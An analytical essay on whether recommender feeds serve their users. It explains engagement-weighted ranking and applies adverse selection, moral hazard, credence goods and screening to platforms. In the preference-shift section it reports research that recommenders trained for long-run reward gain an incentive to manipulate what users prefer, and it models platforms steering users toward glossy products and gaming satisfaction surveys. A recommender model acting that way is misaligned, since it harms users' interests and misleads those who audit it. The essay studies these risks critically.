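# Do recommender systems serve their users? Hidden information, unverifiable objectives and the evidence

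## How recommender systems rank, and what it means to serve a user

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, products or jobs, for a particular user. The Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage and Netflix are familiar examples. Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, count search engines and shopping sites as less central cases because their users state more of what they are looking for. People rely on recommender systems because nobody could look through all the items. The company that runs the system, the platform, therefore has a large say in what users see first and next (Brown 2026, *Recommended Selves*).

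The platform knows things about the items and its own aims that the user does not, and it can only guess at some of what the user knows about their own life. Economists have long studied this kind of unequal information in the markets for insurance, used cars and professional advice, and their models predict when the better-informed party will behave well. Applying those models to a feed requires some idea of how the platform ranks items and what would count as a good ranking.

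### From thousands of posts to one feed

Slides from the ACM Europe Digital Humanism Summer School (2026) reduce the process to four steps: gather candidate items, predict how the user will react to each, combine the predictions into a score, and sort. X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its main feed, so the steps are easy to follow there. In the version that X (2026) released in May, the system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts by strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts. A neural network then takes the user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it, click on it, block its author or report it. A weighted sum then combines these predictions into one score:

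score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and replies carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights, which lower a post's ranking. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code as it stood in August 2026, the model makes about sixty predictions for each post, and scoring cuts a few thousand candidates to 50, of which 35 reach the user. Other platforms work similarly. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) calls the scoring formula a "value model" and describes it, on most platforms, as mainly a weighted sum of predicted interactions. These interactions, informally called engagement, are recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, watch time and session length.

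To see what the weights do, suppose a platform predicts only clicks and replies, and gives a click a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. Post A is an angry claim about a local politician, with a 0.2 chance of a click and a 0.1 chance of a reply. Post B is a friend's account of a trip, with a 0.4 chance of a click and a 0.02 chance of a reply.

- Post A: (1 × 0.2) + (10 × 0.1) = 1.2
- Post B: (1 × 0.4) + (10 × 0.02) = 0.6

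Post A ranks first. Suppose the user would say, if asked, that they would rather see B. The scores would not change, because the formula has no term for that answer. The order does depend on the weights, with the two posts tying at a reply weight of 2.5 and B ranking first at any lower weight. But A can rank first even when the predictions are perfectly accurate. *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2025) makes the same point about machine learning in general, that more accurate predictions do not by themselves produce better outcomes in social settings.

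The ten-to-one ratio is realistic. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the weights in X's August code as about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The weights also compensate for how rare each action is, so a higher weight doesn't necessarily mean that X cares more about that action. If a user likes one post in 25 and replies to one in 250 (invented figures), the like and reply terms both average 0.02 (0.5 × 0.04 and 5 × 0.004).

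The rumour that one report cancels 468 likes came from a similar mistake. A report has a weight of −234, but the weight multiplies the predicted chance that one viewer will report the post, not the number of other people who have reported it. If a viewer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting a post, its score for that viewer falls by 0.234, about as much as a 47% chance of a like would add.

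X also adjusts the scores after the sum. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. The weights also change between releases, so any judgement about "the algorithm" applies to one version of it. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reports that the weight on a predicted "not interested" tap went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December.

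### The parties, and what each cannot see

Besides the user and the platform, at least three other parties have a stake in the ranking. Creators and sellers supply the items and want an audience. Advertisers fund many platforms. Regulators set rules for all of them but have much less information than the platform does. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that feeds serve advertisers first and users second, because platforms tune them for session length, engagement and return visits, which measure the attention they can sell. The essay infers this from how the companies earn their money, which doesn't show how far serving advertisers diverges from serving users in practice.

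Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent, as when a house seller hires an estate agent. Problems arise when the agent has other interests and the principal cannot monitor it closely. *The Principal–Agent Problem in User–Algorithm Interactions* applies this idea to short-video apps, with users as principals and the recommender system as their agent. For most purposes it is clearer to treat the platform as the agent, because its staff choose the weights and it, unlike the software, has income to protect. Even then the comparison is inexact, because users of a free app never gave the platform instructions and do not pay it, while advertisers do pay it and are also its principals.

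Hidden information, meaning a relevant fact that only one party knows, enters this relationship in three places.

A platform can know more than its users about the quality of an item. A user sees a headline or a thumbnail, and learns whether a twenty-minute video was worth the time only after watching it, while the platform has records of how thousands of earlier viewers reacted. Sellers may know things that the platform doesn't, such as a fault in a blender that no buyer has yet encountered. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) adds that creators also lack information. The platform may know the tastes of all its users, but each creator meets only a small fraction of them, so creators may never make things that many people would have valued.

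**The platform's objective.** Users see the order of posts but have to guess the reasons for it, and they often guess wrong. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites work by Dokoupil and Peska in which users' ideas of what a system optimises differed substantially from what it did optimise. Published weights only partly explain a ranking. A weight reflects both the value of an action and its rarity, and Mick found a new rule in X's code that depends on a switch outside the public files.

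The platform records what users do, but it does not observe facts that bear on their interests, such as whether a user has an exam in the morning or opened the app only to write to their sister. In the textbook case of hidden information, the informed party knows the fact and withholds it. Here, however, users are often unsure themselves what they want from an evening online, and some find out only afterwards.

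### Engagement, stated preference and considered interest

"What the user wants" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement about feeds comes from sliding between them.

Engagement is what the user does. Platforms collect huge amounts of data on it at almost no cost, and the usual accuracy measures for recommender systems are calculated as if this data showed users' true satisfaction.

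Stated preference is what users say they want when asked. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) separates surveys about a single item from surveys about the whole experience, such as YouTube's question about whether today's homepage had too many "clickbait" videos. Platforms can have a commercial reason to run these surveys. Several told the paper's researchers that at least one of their models for predicting item-survey answers correlated with long-term retention, though other surveys showed no such link and the researchers knew of no clear public evidence. The main practical obstacle is the small amount of data. Surveys yield orders of magnitude less than observation, as *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) notes while presenting a formal model of users whose impulses and reflective judgement conflict.

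Considered interest is what the user would want from the system on reflection, taking into account the time they spend on it. Vendrov and Nixon describe a similar idea, which is what people would want to do if they had more information and more time to deliberate. Nobody can observe considered interest directly. It also need not involve self-improvement. For example, a nurse who finishes a night shift and, after thinking it over calmly, wants half an hour of silly videos has a considered interest in watching them.

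A person's clicks, stated preferences and considered preferences can all differ. Someone may click on celebrity gossip every night, say in a survey that they want more documentaries, and on reflection want a short list and an early bedtime. The survey misses the last of these partly because it asks about one video at a time. Someone can honestly rate forty videos in a row as worth watching and still have wasted the evening. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) warns that asking people for their preferences can also lead them to misrepresent those preferences to get better recommendations.

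The usual defence of recommender systems is that they make people better off by estimating what they prefer and giving it to them. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that research on recommender systems has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare relate, and relies instead on economic theories that later work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences has contradicted. Their criticism means that a rise in clicks is not enough to show that a feed makes people better off. That also requires arguments that the clicks reflect what people prefer and that getting what they prefer benefits them. The criticism does not show that feeds make people worse off.

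A usable definition has to keep these steps apart. Let W(r) be how well a user fares under ranking r, judged by their considered interest, after subtracting the cost of the time they spend. Then:

*Ranking r serves the user, relative to a baseline b, if W(r) is greater than W(b).*

Engagement and stated preference are evidence about W, and either may be good evidence in one setting and poor in another. A click on a job advert followed by an application is probably better evidence of a person's interests than a click on a photograph of a car crash.

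### Compared with what?

The baseline b matters as much as anything else in the definition. Two users might get the same pleasure and information from a feed but differ in what else they could do with their time. In invented numbers, a minute away from the feed might be worth 1 point to one of them and 2 points to the other, who is behind on a deadline.

| What the user gets | Value of items seen | Minutes spent | Net value, minute worth 1 | Net value, minute worth 2 |
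|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 5 | 10 | −5 | −15 |
| Chronological feed | 45 | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Engagement ranking | 70 | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Best feasible ranking | 80 | 25 | 55 | 30 |
| Not using the platform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The engagement ranking beats everything except the best feasible ranking for the user with time to spare, but it beats only random order for the user with a deadline, who would do better to close the app. Their engagement records are identical, with the same items and the same forty minutes, so a platform that looked only at its logs could not tell them apart.

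Almost any working recommender system does better than random order, so the fact that people would hate a random feed is only weak support for current ones. A chronological feed is a more serious alternative because a platform could switch to it immediately. It is not neutral, since it favours accounts that post often, and its quality depends on how carefully the user chose whom to follow.

The best feasible ranking is the standard for a faithful agent, and the hardest to define. Boutilier and colleagues start with an "omniscient" recommender that knows every user's tastes exactly. They represent a user u and a creator's content c as lists of numbers, so that the product u · c measures how much that user would gain from that content, and the ideal system gives each user the c with the highest product. They then describe the model's limits. No platform knows these numbers, tastes change, and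 users benefit from long use rather than from a single match. A system that ignores what creators need may also lose the creators its users rely on. "Feasible" therefore has to mean the best the platform could do with what it knows or could reasonably find out. Under this standard, a platform that buried a post because it could not have known the user would love it has made an honest mistake, which is different from knowing and ranking something more profitable above it.

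Even the seemingly simplest comparison, with not using the platform, requires choosing whether one person quits or everyone does. A person who quits while all their friends stay loses contact that they would keep if everybody left together.

The right baseline depends on who is asking. Someone thinking of deleting an app should compare it with life without the app. A regulator considering whether to require a chronological option should compare the platform's feed with that option. Someone who accuses a platform of betraying its users should compare its feed with the best feasible ranking, because a feed can be better than every easy alternative and still provide less than half the benefit it could.

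When a system serves millions of users, a change in the weights will usually help some and hurt others, and someone has to decide how to add up the gains and losses. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* draws on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and finds it useful for exposing such trade-offs. It also concludes that designers can't leave the decision entirely to a formula, because someone still has to choose, for example, what people vote on.

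### A user who asks for partisan content

Suppose Daniel clicks on commentators from his own party and tells a platform to show him more of them, and the platform does so. His engagement and stated preference agree, so whether the platform serves him depends entirely on his considered interest.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the platform's engagement-based algorithm picked for them. Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences instead reduced angry and partisan content and hostility toward the other side, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers.

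Under the definition above, whether Daniel's feed serves him depends on whether he would still ask for it if he were better informed. If one of his favourite commentators invents quotations, and Daniel would drop that commentator on finding out, then a feed that keeps promoting them does not serve him, even though he asked for it. If he already knows what the other side argues and still prefers to hear from his own, the feed serves him. It may still harm other people, say by making politics nastier. A regulator could reasonably act on that harm, but because it falls on others, it is not a failure to serve Daniel.

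The idea of "considered interest" could give anyone who dislikes Daniel's politics an excuse to overrule him for his own good. As a partial safeguard, anyone who claims that Daniel would want something else on reflection should be able to name the fact that would change his mind, then tell him and see whether it does. Rules about tone don't allow this kind of test. Vendrov and Nixon suggest filtering out text that predictably makes users angry, but they concede that such a filter could suppress fully warranted anger, such as anger at the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina.

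### A user whose preferences the system has changed

The definition so far assumes that the ranking doesn't change the user's interests. Suppose that when Maria joins a video service, she values an hour of cooking lessons at 5 and an hour of celebrity gossip at 2. The system shows her some gossip, she watches it, and the system shows her more. A year later, she values an hour of cooking lessons at 2 and an hour of gossip at 6. A feed full of gossip serves her worse than a feed of cooking lessons by her old preferences, but better by her new ones.

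Franklin (2022) argues that once a system influences the people it learns from, it becomes impossible to know whether it is doing a good job or has changed its users' preferences so that it seems to. Maria's watch time would rise in both cases. The term "self-fulfilling prediction", which Khosrowi and Beck list among their paper's keywords, fits here. The system predicts that Maria will like gossip, shows her gossip because of that prediction, and so helps to make it true. This is a problem for anyone who justifies recommendations by the preferences they satisfy, because the recommendations have partly produced those preferences.

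Recommender systems can amplify or shift users' preferences without anyone intending it. In *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (2021), Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, writing for Facebook's research arm, describe an ordinary feedback loop in which the system treats each view or like as a hint about what to recommend next, and its recommendations become steadily more customised. The training method can make the problem worse. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) argues that training a system for long-run reward creates an incentive to manipulate what users prefer, presumably towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Training it only for the next click removes that incentive, but undesirable shifts can still happen.

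Keeping people's tastes fixed would be a poor remedy, because plenty of people have come to love jazz through a recommendation and are glad of it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) proposes using meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about their own preferences, to distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Maria might have been happy at the outset to come to love jazz, but unhappy to come to love gossip. Brown similarly complains that recommender systems frustrate such second-order desires by relying on uninformative behavioural signals.

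But Brown also gives a reason to doubt that Maria has a self that recommendations haven't shaped. Recommendations can prompt people to question who they are, and if past decisions are part of what makes someone who they are, then so are the recommendations that influenced those decisions. Meta-preferences can change too. After a year of gossip, Maria may be pleased that she has stopped taking herself so seriously, but if she is asked only then, the system will already have influenced her answer.

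A workable rule is to judge the ranking by both the user's earlier and later preferences. The ranking serves the user if it beats the baseline on both, and does not if it loses on both. Where they disagree, as with Maria, the best available tie-breaker is whether she would have accepted the change beforehand, knowing that it was coming and how it would happen. This doesn't fully settle the question, because people are poor judges of lives they have not tried. Applying the rule would require Maria's views before she starts using the system and a comparison group that never gets the ranking, neither of which is in the platform's record of what she watched.

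## Adverse selection: when users cannot tell good rankings from bad

No one can tell from a platform's own records whether its ranking serves Maria, and Maria may not be able to tell either when she chooses between two video apps. If users cannot tell a good ranking from a bad one, a platform gains little by building a good one. Good products can then disappear from the market, which economists call adverse selection. Their standard example is the market for used cars.

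### The market for used cars

Americans call a bad car a "lemon". Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, asked what happens when sellers know which cars are lemons and buyers don't. The argument needs five premises:

1. Cars differ in quality. Call a car's quality x, and suppose that it is spread evenly between 0 and 2.
2. Owners know x. Buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale.
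3. Because buyers cannot tell the cars apart, all cars sell at the same price, p.
4. An owner values a car at x, and so sells only if p is at least x.
5. A buyer values the same car at 1.5x, so both sides could gain from every sale.

If everyone could see quality, every car would go to a buyer who valued it more, provided buyers had the money. Suppose instead that buyers cannot see quality and the price is 1. Owners of cars worth more than 1 keep them, so the cars on sale have an average quality of 0.5. A buyer values such a car at 0.75 and will not pay 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of cars worth more than that withdraw them, the average falls to 0.375, and a buyer values a typical car at about 0.56. At any price p, the average quality is p/2, which is worth 3p/4 to buyers. This is less than p, so no cars are sold, even though each sale would have made both buyer and seller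 better off.

Whether the market collapses completely depends on how low quality can go and how much buyers will pay. According to *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (2026), if quality can be as low as zero, buyers must be willing to pay more than twice the average quality to prevent collapse. If the lowest quality is above zero, slightly more than the average is enough. For example, if the worst car in Akerlof's example has a quality of 0.5 instead of 0, two-thirds of the owners will sell at a price of 1.5. Their cars have an average quality of 1, which buyers value at 1.5, so trade can take place at that price, although the best third of the cars stay off the market.

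Insurers have the same problem with the roles reversed, because the customer knows more than the company. As premiums rise, healthy people drop out and the remaining customers cost more to insure. Akerlof offers this as a reason older Americans struggled to buy medical insurance, and cites a 1956 survey in which 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital coverage, compared with 31% of those over 65.

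### From cars to platforms

Suppose serving platforms rank items by users' considered interests, while engagement-driven platforms rank them by predicted engagement. An hour is worth 10 to a user on a serving platform, 2 on an engagement-driven platform and 5 if spent elsewhere. If users cannot tell the two types apart and a share q of platforms are serving platforms, an hour on a platform is worth 10q + 2(1 − q) on average. Users should join if this is at least 5, which requires q to be at least 37.5%.

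In this example, a serving platform earns 3 per user and an engagement-driven one earns 5, while each spends 4 per user on running costs. The serving platforms therefore lose money and close. An hour on a typical platform is then worth 2, so users should leave too.

Good cars disappear from the car market because the price falls, whereas the serving platform loses 1 per user from the start, even if everybody recognises it. Hidden information matters here because it makes the obvious remedy, charging a fee, harder to use. If users' benefits and platforms' income are in the same units, a user who recognised a serving platform would pay up to 5 for it, far more than the 1 it loses. A user who can't recognise it will pay only what an average platform is worth, and an engagement-driven platform can charge the same fee. If every platform charges 1, users should join only if at least half of all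 platforms are serving.

Akerlof argues that the cost of dishonest trade includes both the money that cheated customers lose and the honest business that is driven out. The same would hold for platforms, where the lost honest business would be very hard to measure because nobody can survey the users of an app that closed early or never launched.

### Why users have not left

The model predicts an exodus that has not happened, so at least one of its premises or numbers must be wrong.

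Users may be able to tell the types apart to some extent. Suppose only a quarter of platforms are serving, too few for an uninformed user to want to join one. A week's trial leaves a good impression on 80% of users of a serving platform and 30% of users of an engagement-driven one. A platform that makes a good impression on a user then has about a 47% chance of being a serving one, and an hour on it is worth about 5.8 on average. The user should therefore stay with a platform that passes this rough test.

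People may not be very good at this kind of inference, though. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, had 330 people make 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was fake. They could answer each one themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%, and the researchers expected unaided participants to be right about 55% of the time. Taken together, participants who had no information about quality and those who saw an accuracy label delegated 60% of decisions when three of the ten systems were lemons, and still delegated 33% when nine were. Those without information adjusted in the right direction but far too little, and their estimates of the share of lemons did not improve much with practice.

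So users might stay on bad platforms because they underestimate how many platforms are bad. But the experiment made learning unusually hard because it replaced the ten systems after every decision. Participants couldn't go back to one that had worked, whereas people open the same few apps every day. The accuracy label exposed only two-thirds of the lemons, but participants who saw it still earned the equivalent of about 1.2 more correct answers in ten when lemons were rare. The gain was about 0.8 when six systems in ten were lemons, with no clear gain when nine were.

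The alternative may also be worth less than 5. A user stuck in a hospital waiting room, whose next-best use of the hour is worth 1, should stay even if every platform is engagement-driven. Users differ in what else they could do, so a decline in quality would probably drive away those with better options and keep the rest. This is slower and less visible than a collapse.

Users may also stay because the rankings are worth having. The figure of 2 is invented, and if the true figure were 6, nobody should leave, even though users would get 4 less than from a platform that served them. Continued use is compatible with all of these explanations. At most it suggests that users prefer the platform to whatever they would otherwise do, and it provides almost no evidence about how the platform compares with the best feasible ranking.

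### Fixed quality or a later choice

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, defines adverse selection as a principal's inability to assess an agent fully before the agreement, and moral hazard as an inability to observe whether the agent's actions serve the principal. Unlike the owner of a used car, who can hide a fault but usually did not choose it, a platform can change its ranking after users have joined, as X did when it changed a published weight between August and December 2026. The problem is therefore at least partly one of moral hazard.

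With moral hazard, it hardly matters how many platforms start out with good intentions. Once users have joined, each platform can earn 5 per user from an engagement ranking but only 3 from a serving one, so it chooses engagement. Users who foresee this should stay away even if every founder promises otherwise. The exception is a founder willing to give up the extra 2 per user. That willingness is closer to a fixed type, and users can't see it, so moral hazard and adverse selection can be present at once.

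The distinction affects which remedies could work. If platform types were fixed, a reliable guide to platforms at sign-up would solve most of the problem. With moral hazard, the guide goes out of date when a platform changes its weights. Users would need a way to notice the change and respond, or platforms would need a way to commit to their weights in advance. Akerlof points to a similar difference in insurance. A government scheme can avoid the adverse selection that ruins private insurance for older people, but it suffers as much as a private insurer from moral hazard in the strict sense, such as customers taking less care once insured.

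### What users can judge afterwards

Both problems are milder if users find out how good a ranking was after using it. Economists classify goods by when the buyer can judge them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which buyers can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which they can judge only by consuming it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, which buyers may be unable to judge even afterwards. With repairs, a common example, a customer who has paid may still worry that the expert did unnecessary work or charged for work never done (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*).

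A recommendation can be either an experience good or a credence good, depending on what users compare it with. Someone who has watched a twenty-minute video usually has a fair idea of whether it was worth the time. Deleting the app for a month is a decent but rather noisy test of whether the feed is better than no feed. But whether the feed is as good as the best feasible ranking is much closer to a credence question, because users never see most of what the platform left out. For example, a jobseeker who takes a decent job from the top of the list will not find out about the better one on the ninth page.

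Even when users eventually find out, it may take them a long time. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that offers a user one of several products at a time, each of high or low quality. A low-quality product may at first be "glossy", meaning that something attractive hides its faults. For example, a mobile game may give new players easy wins before it asks for money. While the gloss lasts, the user gets no bad news and takes that as a sign of quality. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ, and after that bad news arrives at a rate γ, so a user of a glossy product takes 1/ρ + 1/γ on average to discover the truth. If γ is 1 per week, that is two weeks when ρ is also 1 per week, but eleven weeks when ρ is 0.1.

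The model compares a platform that knows no more than the user with one that has learned from similar users which products are glossy. When gloss wears off quickly, the better-informed platform has little to gain from glossy products and steers the user towards good ones, so its knowledge benefits the user. When gloss lasts, the platform makes more money by offering glossy products, and the user is worse off than before the platform had the data. Adding products then harms the user further, because the platform has more glossy ones to choose from.

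These results depend on users not realising what the platform knows. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a fully rational user could treat any departure from the most promising product as a sign of manipulation, which would stop the platform from exploiting its knowledge. Real users are probably somewhere between unaware and fully rational. Many suspect that apps are trying to hook them, but few could say which videos the platform chose for that reason.

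Repeated use gives users some power. Akerlof observes that a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less of that brand. To see when this works for platforms, suppose that running costs are 2 per user per month rather than 4, so that a serving platform's profit is 1 per user per month and an engagement-driven platform's is 3. Suppose also that a platform values next month's profit at 95% of this month's, and that users who discover they have been badly served leave for good.

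| When users notice | Value to the platform of exploiting them | Value of serving them indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 month | 3 | 20 |
| After 7 months | 18.1 | 20 |
| After 8 months | 20.2 | 20 |
| Never | 60 | 20 |

Reputation keeps this platform honest only if users notice within seven months, and it fails worst for anything users can never judge. It also requires the lower running costs, because at the original cost of 4, a platform that serves its users loses money every month, and no concern for the future would make that worthwhile.

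The conditions are better for the sellers on a platform, at least when customers can judge the product quickly and tell each other. Luo, Lin and Skiti (2018), in *Review Rating-based Platform Screening and New Complementor Entry*, studied a Chinese app through which people sell home-cooked meals to their neighbours. The app had recommended nearby cooks regardless of their ratings, but in July 2016 it began putting the highest-rated first. About 6% fewer new cooks joined each day, but average ratings rose for both new and existing cooks. The researchers interpret this as a reduction in adverse selection, but the evidence is only suggestive. The app made the change for everyone on the same day, so there was no unaffected group of cooks for comparison, and ratings might have been rising anyway.

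### Selection among items

Akerlof describes merchants as making a living by identifying good products for people who can't. The cooking app did this job for its users. All recommender systems do something like this, and how well they do it depends on what the score measures.

Suppose an item's score is the sum of two things: its value to the user, and its moreishness, meaning its pull to consume one more item whether or not the user values that on reflection. Suppose also that both follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution across items. Then:

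expected value above average = [Cov(value, score) ÷ Var(score)] × score above average

Here Var (variance) measures how much a quantity varies, and Cov (covariance) measures how much two quantities rise and fall together.

If value and moreishness are independent and each has a variance of 1, the covariance of value and score is 1 and the variance of the score is 2. An item that scores 4 above average therefore has an expected value only 2 above average, and the other 2 is expected moreishness. The ranking still helps, since the item is better on average than a random one.

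Now suppose that value has a variance of 1, moreishness has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, so more moreish items tend to be less valuable. The covariance of value and score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the variance of the score is 1 + 4 − 3 = 2. An item that scores 4 above average now has an expected value 1 *below* average, so a user would do better with a random item.

| Expected value of the item, relative to average | Value and moreishness independent | Covariance of −1.5 |
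|---|---|---|
| An item scoring 4 above average | +2 | −1 |
| The top-scoring item of 50 | +1.6 | −0.8 |
| The top-scoring item of 1,000 | +2.3 | −1.1 |

A larger catalogue helps users in the independent case and hurts them in the negative one, much as in the model of glossy products.

Heicklen's *Toward a Broader Conception of Adverse Selection* gives an everyday example of this reasoning. In a crowded food court, the restaurant with free tables is probably worse than it looks, because other people have already chosen to eat elsewhere. The lesson is to ask how something came to be available to you. An item appears in a feed because it beat thousands of others on predicted engagement, so its moreishness is probably well above average. Heicklen adds that a mediocre meal may still be better than going hungry, and a feed of overrated items may likewise be better than no feed. This use of "adverse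 selection" is looser than Akerlof's, since good items need not leave the market and may just sit further down the list, where few people see them.

A higher score predicts lower value only if the covariance is negative and larger in size than the variance of value, which here means below −1. Some evidence also suggests a positive covariance. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can attract engagement through quality or through tricks such as clickbait. In the model, the two tend to go together because a creator who uses more tricks has to offer more quality to keep people from leaving. The paper also reports a positive correlation between them in data from Twitter.

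That makes a simple trade-off between quality and tricks look less likely, but quality in their model differs from value to the user, because tricks reduce the user's benefit. If each unit of trickery adds 0.5 to an item's score and subtracts 0.5 from its value, and quality has a variance of 1 and trickery a variance of 4, the covariance of value and score is 1 − 0.25 × 4 = 0, whatever the correlation between quality and trickery. The score would therefore be uncorrelated with value to the user, even if the best creators were also the most manipulative.

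Ragebait, meaning posts designed to make people angry, is a plausible real example of content that scores high but has low value. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reports research that found that X's ranking favours it. Showing that this makes users worse off would also require evidence of how much they value those posts.

### Selection among creators

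So far we have assumed a fixed set of items, but creators adapt to what succeeds. Imagine a science writer who spends ten hours on a careful post and gets 2,000 views, then spends twenty minutes on a sneer at a rival and gets 5,000. The writer may start sneering more often, or may leave the platform to people who enjoy sneering. Leaving is adverse selection much as Akerlof described it, while staying and sneering more is closer to moral hazard, because the writer chooses lower quality when the ranking rewards it. Users see fewer careful posts in both cases.

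Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that engagement ranking works as a selection environment. It rewards some messages, people who post learn which messages spread, and the supply of information available to everyone gradually changes. On the blog *Never Met a Science*, Munger goes further and argues that the audience's feedback to producers is by far the largest effect of social media. Neither author measures how much the supply has changed.

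Immorlica and colleagues model how this could affect users. Creators in the model choose how much quality and trickery to put into their content, and the platform shows each user the most engaging item that the user would still be willing to consume. Tricks raise engagement with less effort than quality does, so creators have a reason to keep adding them until users are almost unwilling to consume the content. Under random recommendations, tricks win no extra audience, so creators have no reason to use them. Users can therefore be worse off under engagement ranking than under random recommendations. The platform can lose too. Ranking by engagement maximises engagement for a fixed set of items, but ranking by quality can produce more engagement once creators respond.

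The model also implies, less intuitively, that making tricks more costly can lower the average quality of what people consume, because creators who use fewer tricks need less quality to make up for them. Users are not necessarily worse off, since they also put up with fewer tricks.

The model generously assumes that users can see how much quality and trickery an item contains before they consume it, and that they never choose one that leaves them worse off than not using the platform. Real users regularly choose such items. But real creators are less single-minded than the model's, and many would keep writing careful posts for a small audience.

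Changes in supply are also hard to detect with the usual experiment, in which researchers give some users a chronological feed and leave the rest with the engagement ranking. Both groups see posts by the same creators, who have spent years learning what the engagement ranking rewards. If the science writer has already quit, neither group will see the writer's careful posts, so the comparison will not measure their loss.

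## Screening: offers and limits that could separate the types

Users who cannot tell whether a platform serves them or pursues engagement may still be able to make an offer, or set a test, to which the two types would respond differently. Economists call this screening. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, summarises the classic example, a model of insurance by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz. Insurers offer two policies. One covers losses in full at a high premium. The other has a lower premium but also a deductible, a part of the loss that the customer must pay. High-risk customers choose full cover and low-risk customers choose the deductible, so their choices reveal their risk.

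An outcome is separating if different types behave differently, as they do here, and pooling if they behave alike. Separation usually leaves someone worse off, and in this model it is the low-risk customers. They would like full cover at a premium that matches their risk, but no insurer can offer it without also attracting high-risk customers.

A user or regulator can screen platforms to find out which ones serve users. A platform can also screen its users to find out how much each of them would pay or put up with.

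### When a test separates platforms

The economist Michael Spence studied a closely related problem, in which the informed party moves first. Workers know how productive they are and employers don't, so productive workers may get a degree to prove it. Spence assumed that the degree adds nothing to productivity and is simply easier for productive people to get. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences draws the general lesson that such a signal works only if its cost differs enough between the types. The same condition applies to a test set by users or a regulator:

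*cost to a serving platform < reward for passing < cost to an engagement-driven platform*

Suppose a regulator awards a seal to platforms that reach a certain score in a user satisfaction survey, and the seal brings extra business worth 2 per user. Reaching the score costs a serving platform 1 per user and an engagement-driven platform 3. A serving platform gains 1 per user by earning the seal, while an engagement-driven one would lose 1, so only serving platforms earn it.

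The cost of 3 fits the earlier example, in which an engagement ranking earned 5 per user and a serving ranking earned 3. To pass, an engagement-driven platform has to give up that extra 2 and spend the same 1 on the survey as any other platform. A larger reward could therefore persuade it to change its ranking. With a reward of 3.5, it would gain 0.5 by passing, but only if it made that change. Users could no longer tell from the seal which type of platform they were on, but they would be well served on both. The test would then address moral hazard rather than adverse selection, so the regulator would have to keep repeating it.

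Now suppose engineers find a cheaper way to raise the score, such as sending the survey only after videos that users are likely to have enjoyed. If this costs 1.5, an engagement-driven platform gains 0.5 without changing its ranking. Both types then pass, and users learn nothing from the seal. Cutting the reward to 1.25 would separate the types again, but it would not keep serving platforms in business. In the earlier example, a serving platform lost 1 per user before it took any test, so it needs a reward of at least 2 to cover both that loss and the cost of the test. A reward that large also makes gaming profitable. If gaming cost less than 1, no reward would separate the types.

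A satisfaction score is therefore less informative the easier it is to fake. Auditors could make faking harder, for example by choosing which users to survey and when.

### Subscriptions, guarantees and bans

A subscription can meet the same condition if it replaces advertising. Suppose a platform drops all adverts and charges 4 per user. A serving platform loses 3 in advertising income and gains 1 overall. An engagement-driven platform loses 5 in advertising income and is worse off by 1. Only serving platforms would switch, and their users would be better off, since an hour worth 10 minus a fee of 4 leaves 6, compared with 5 elsewhere. A fee charged on top of advertising would not separate the types, because both would gain from it.

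The weak point is the assumption that engagement makes money only through adverts. A subscription service needs people to renew, and if its managers find that people who watch more are more likely to do so, they may keep ranking by engagement. Giving up adverts removes one reason to hold people's attention, but it does not show that a platform ranks by their considered interest.

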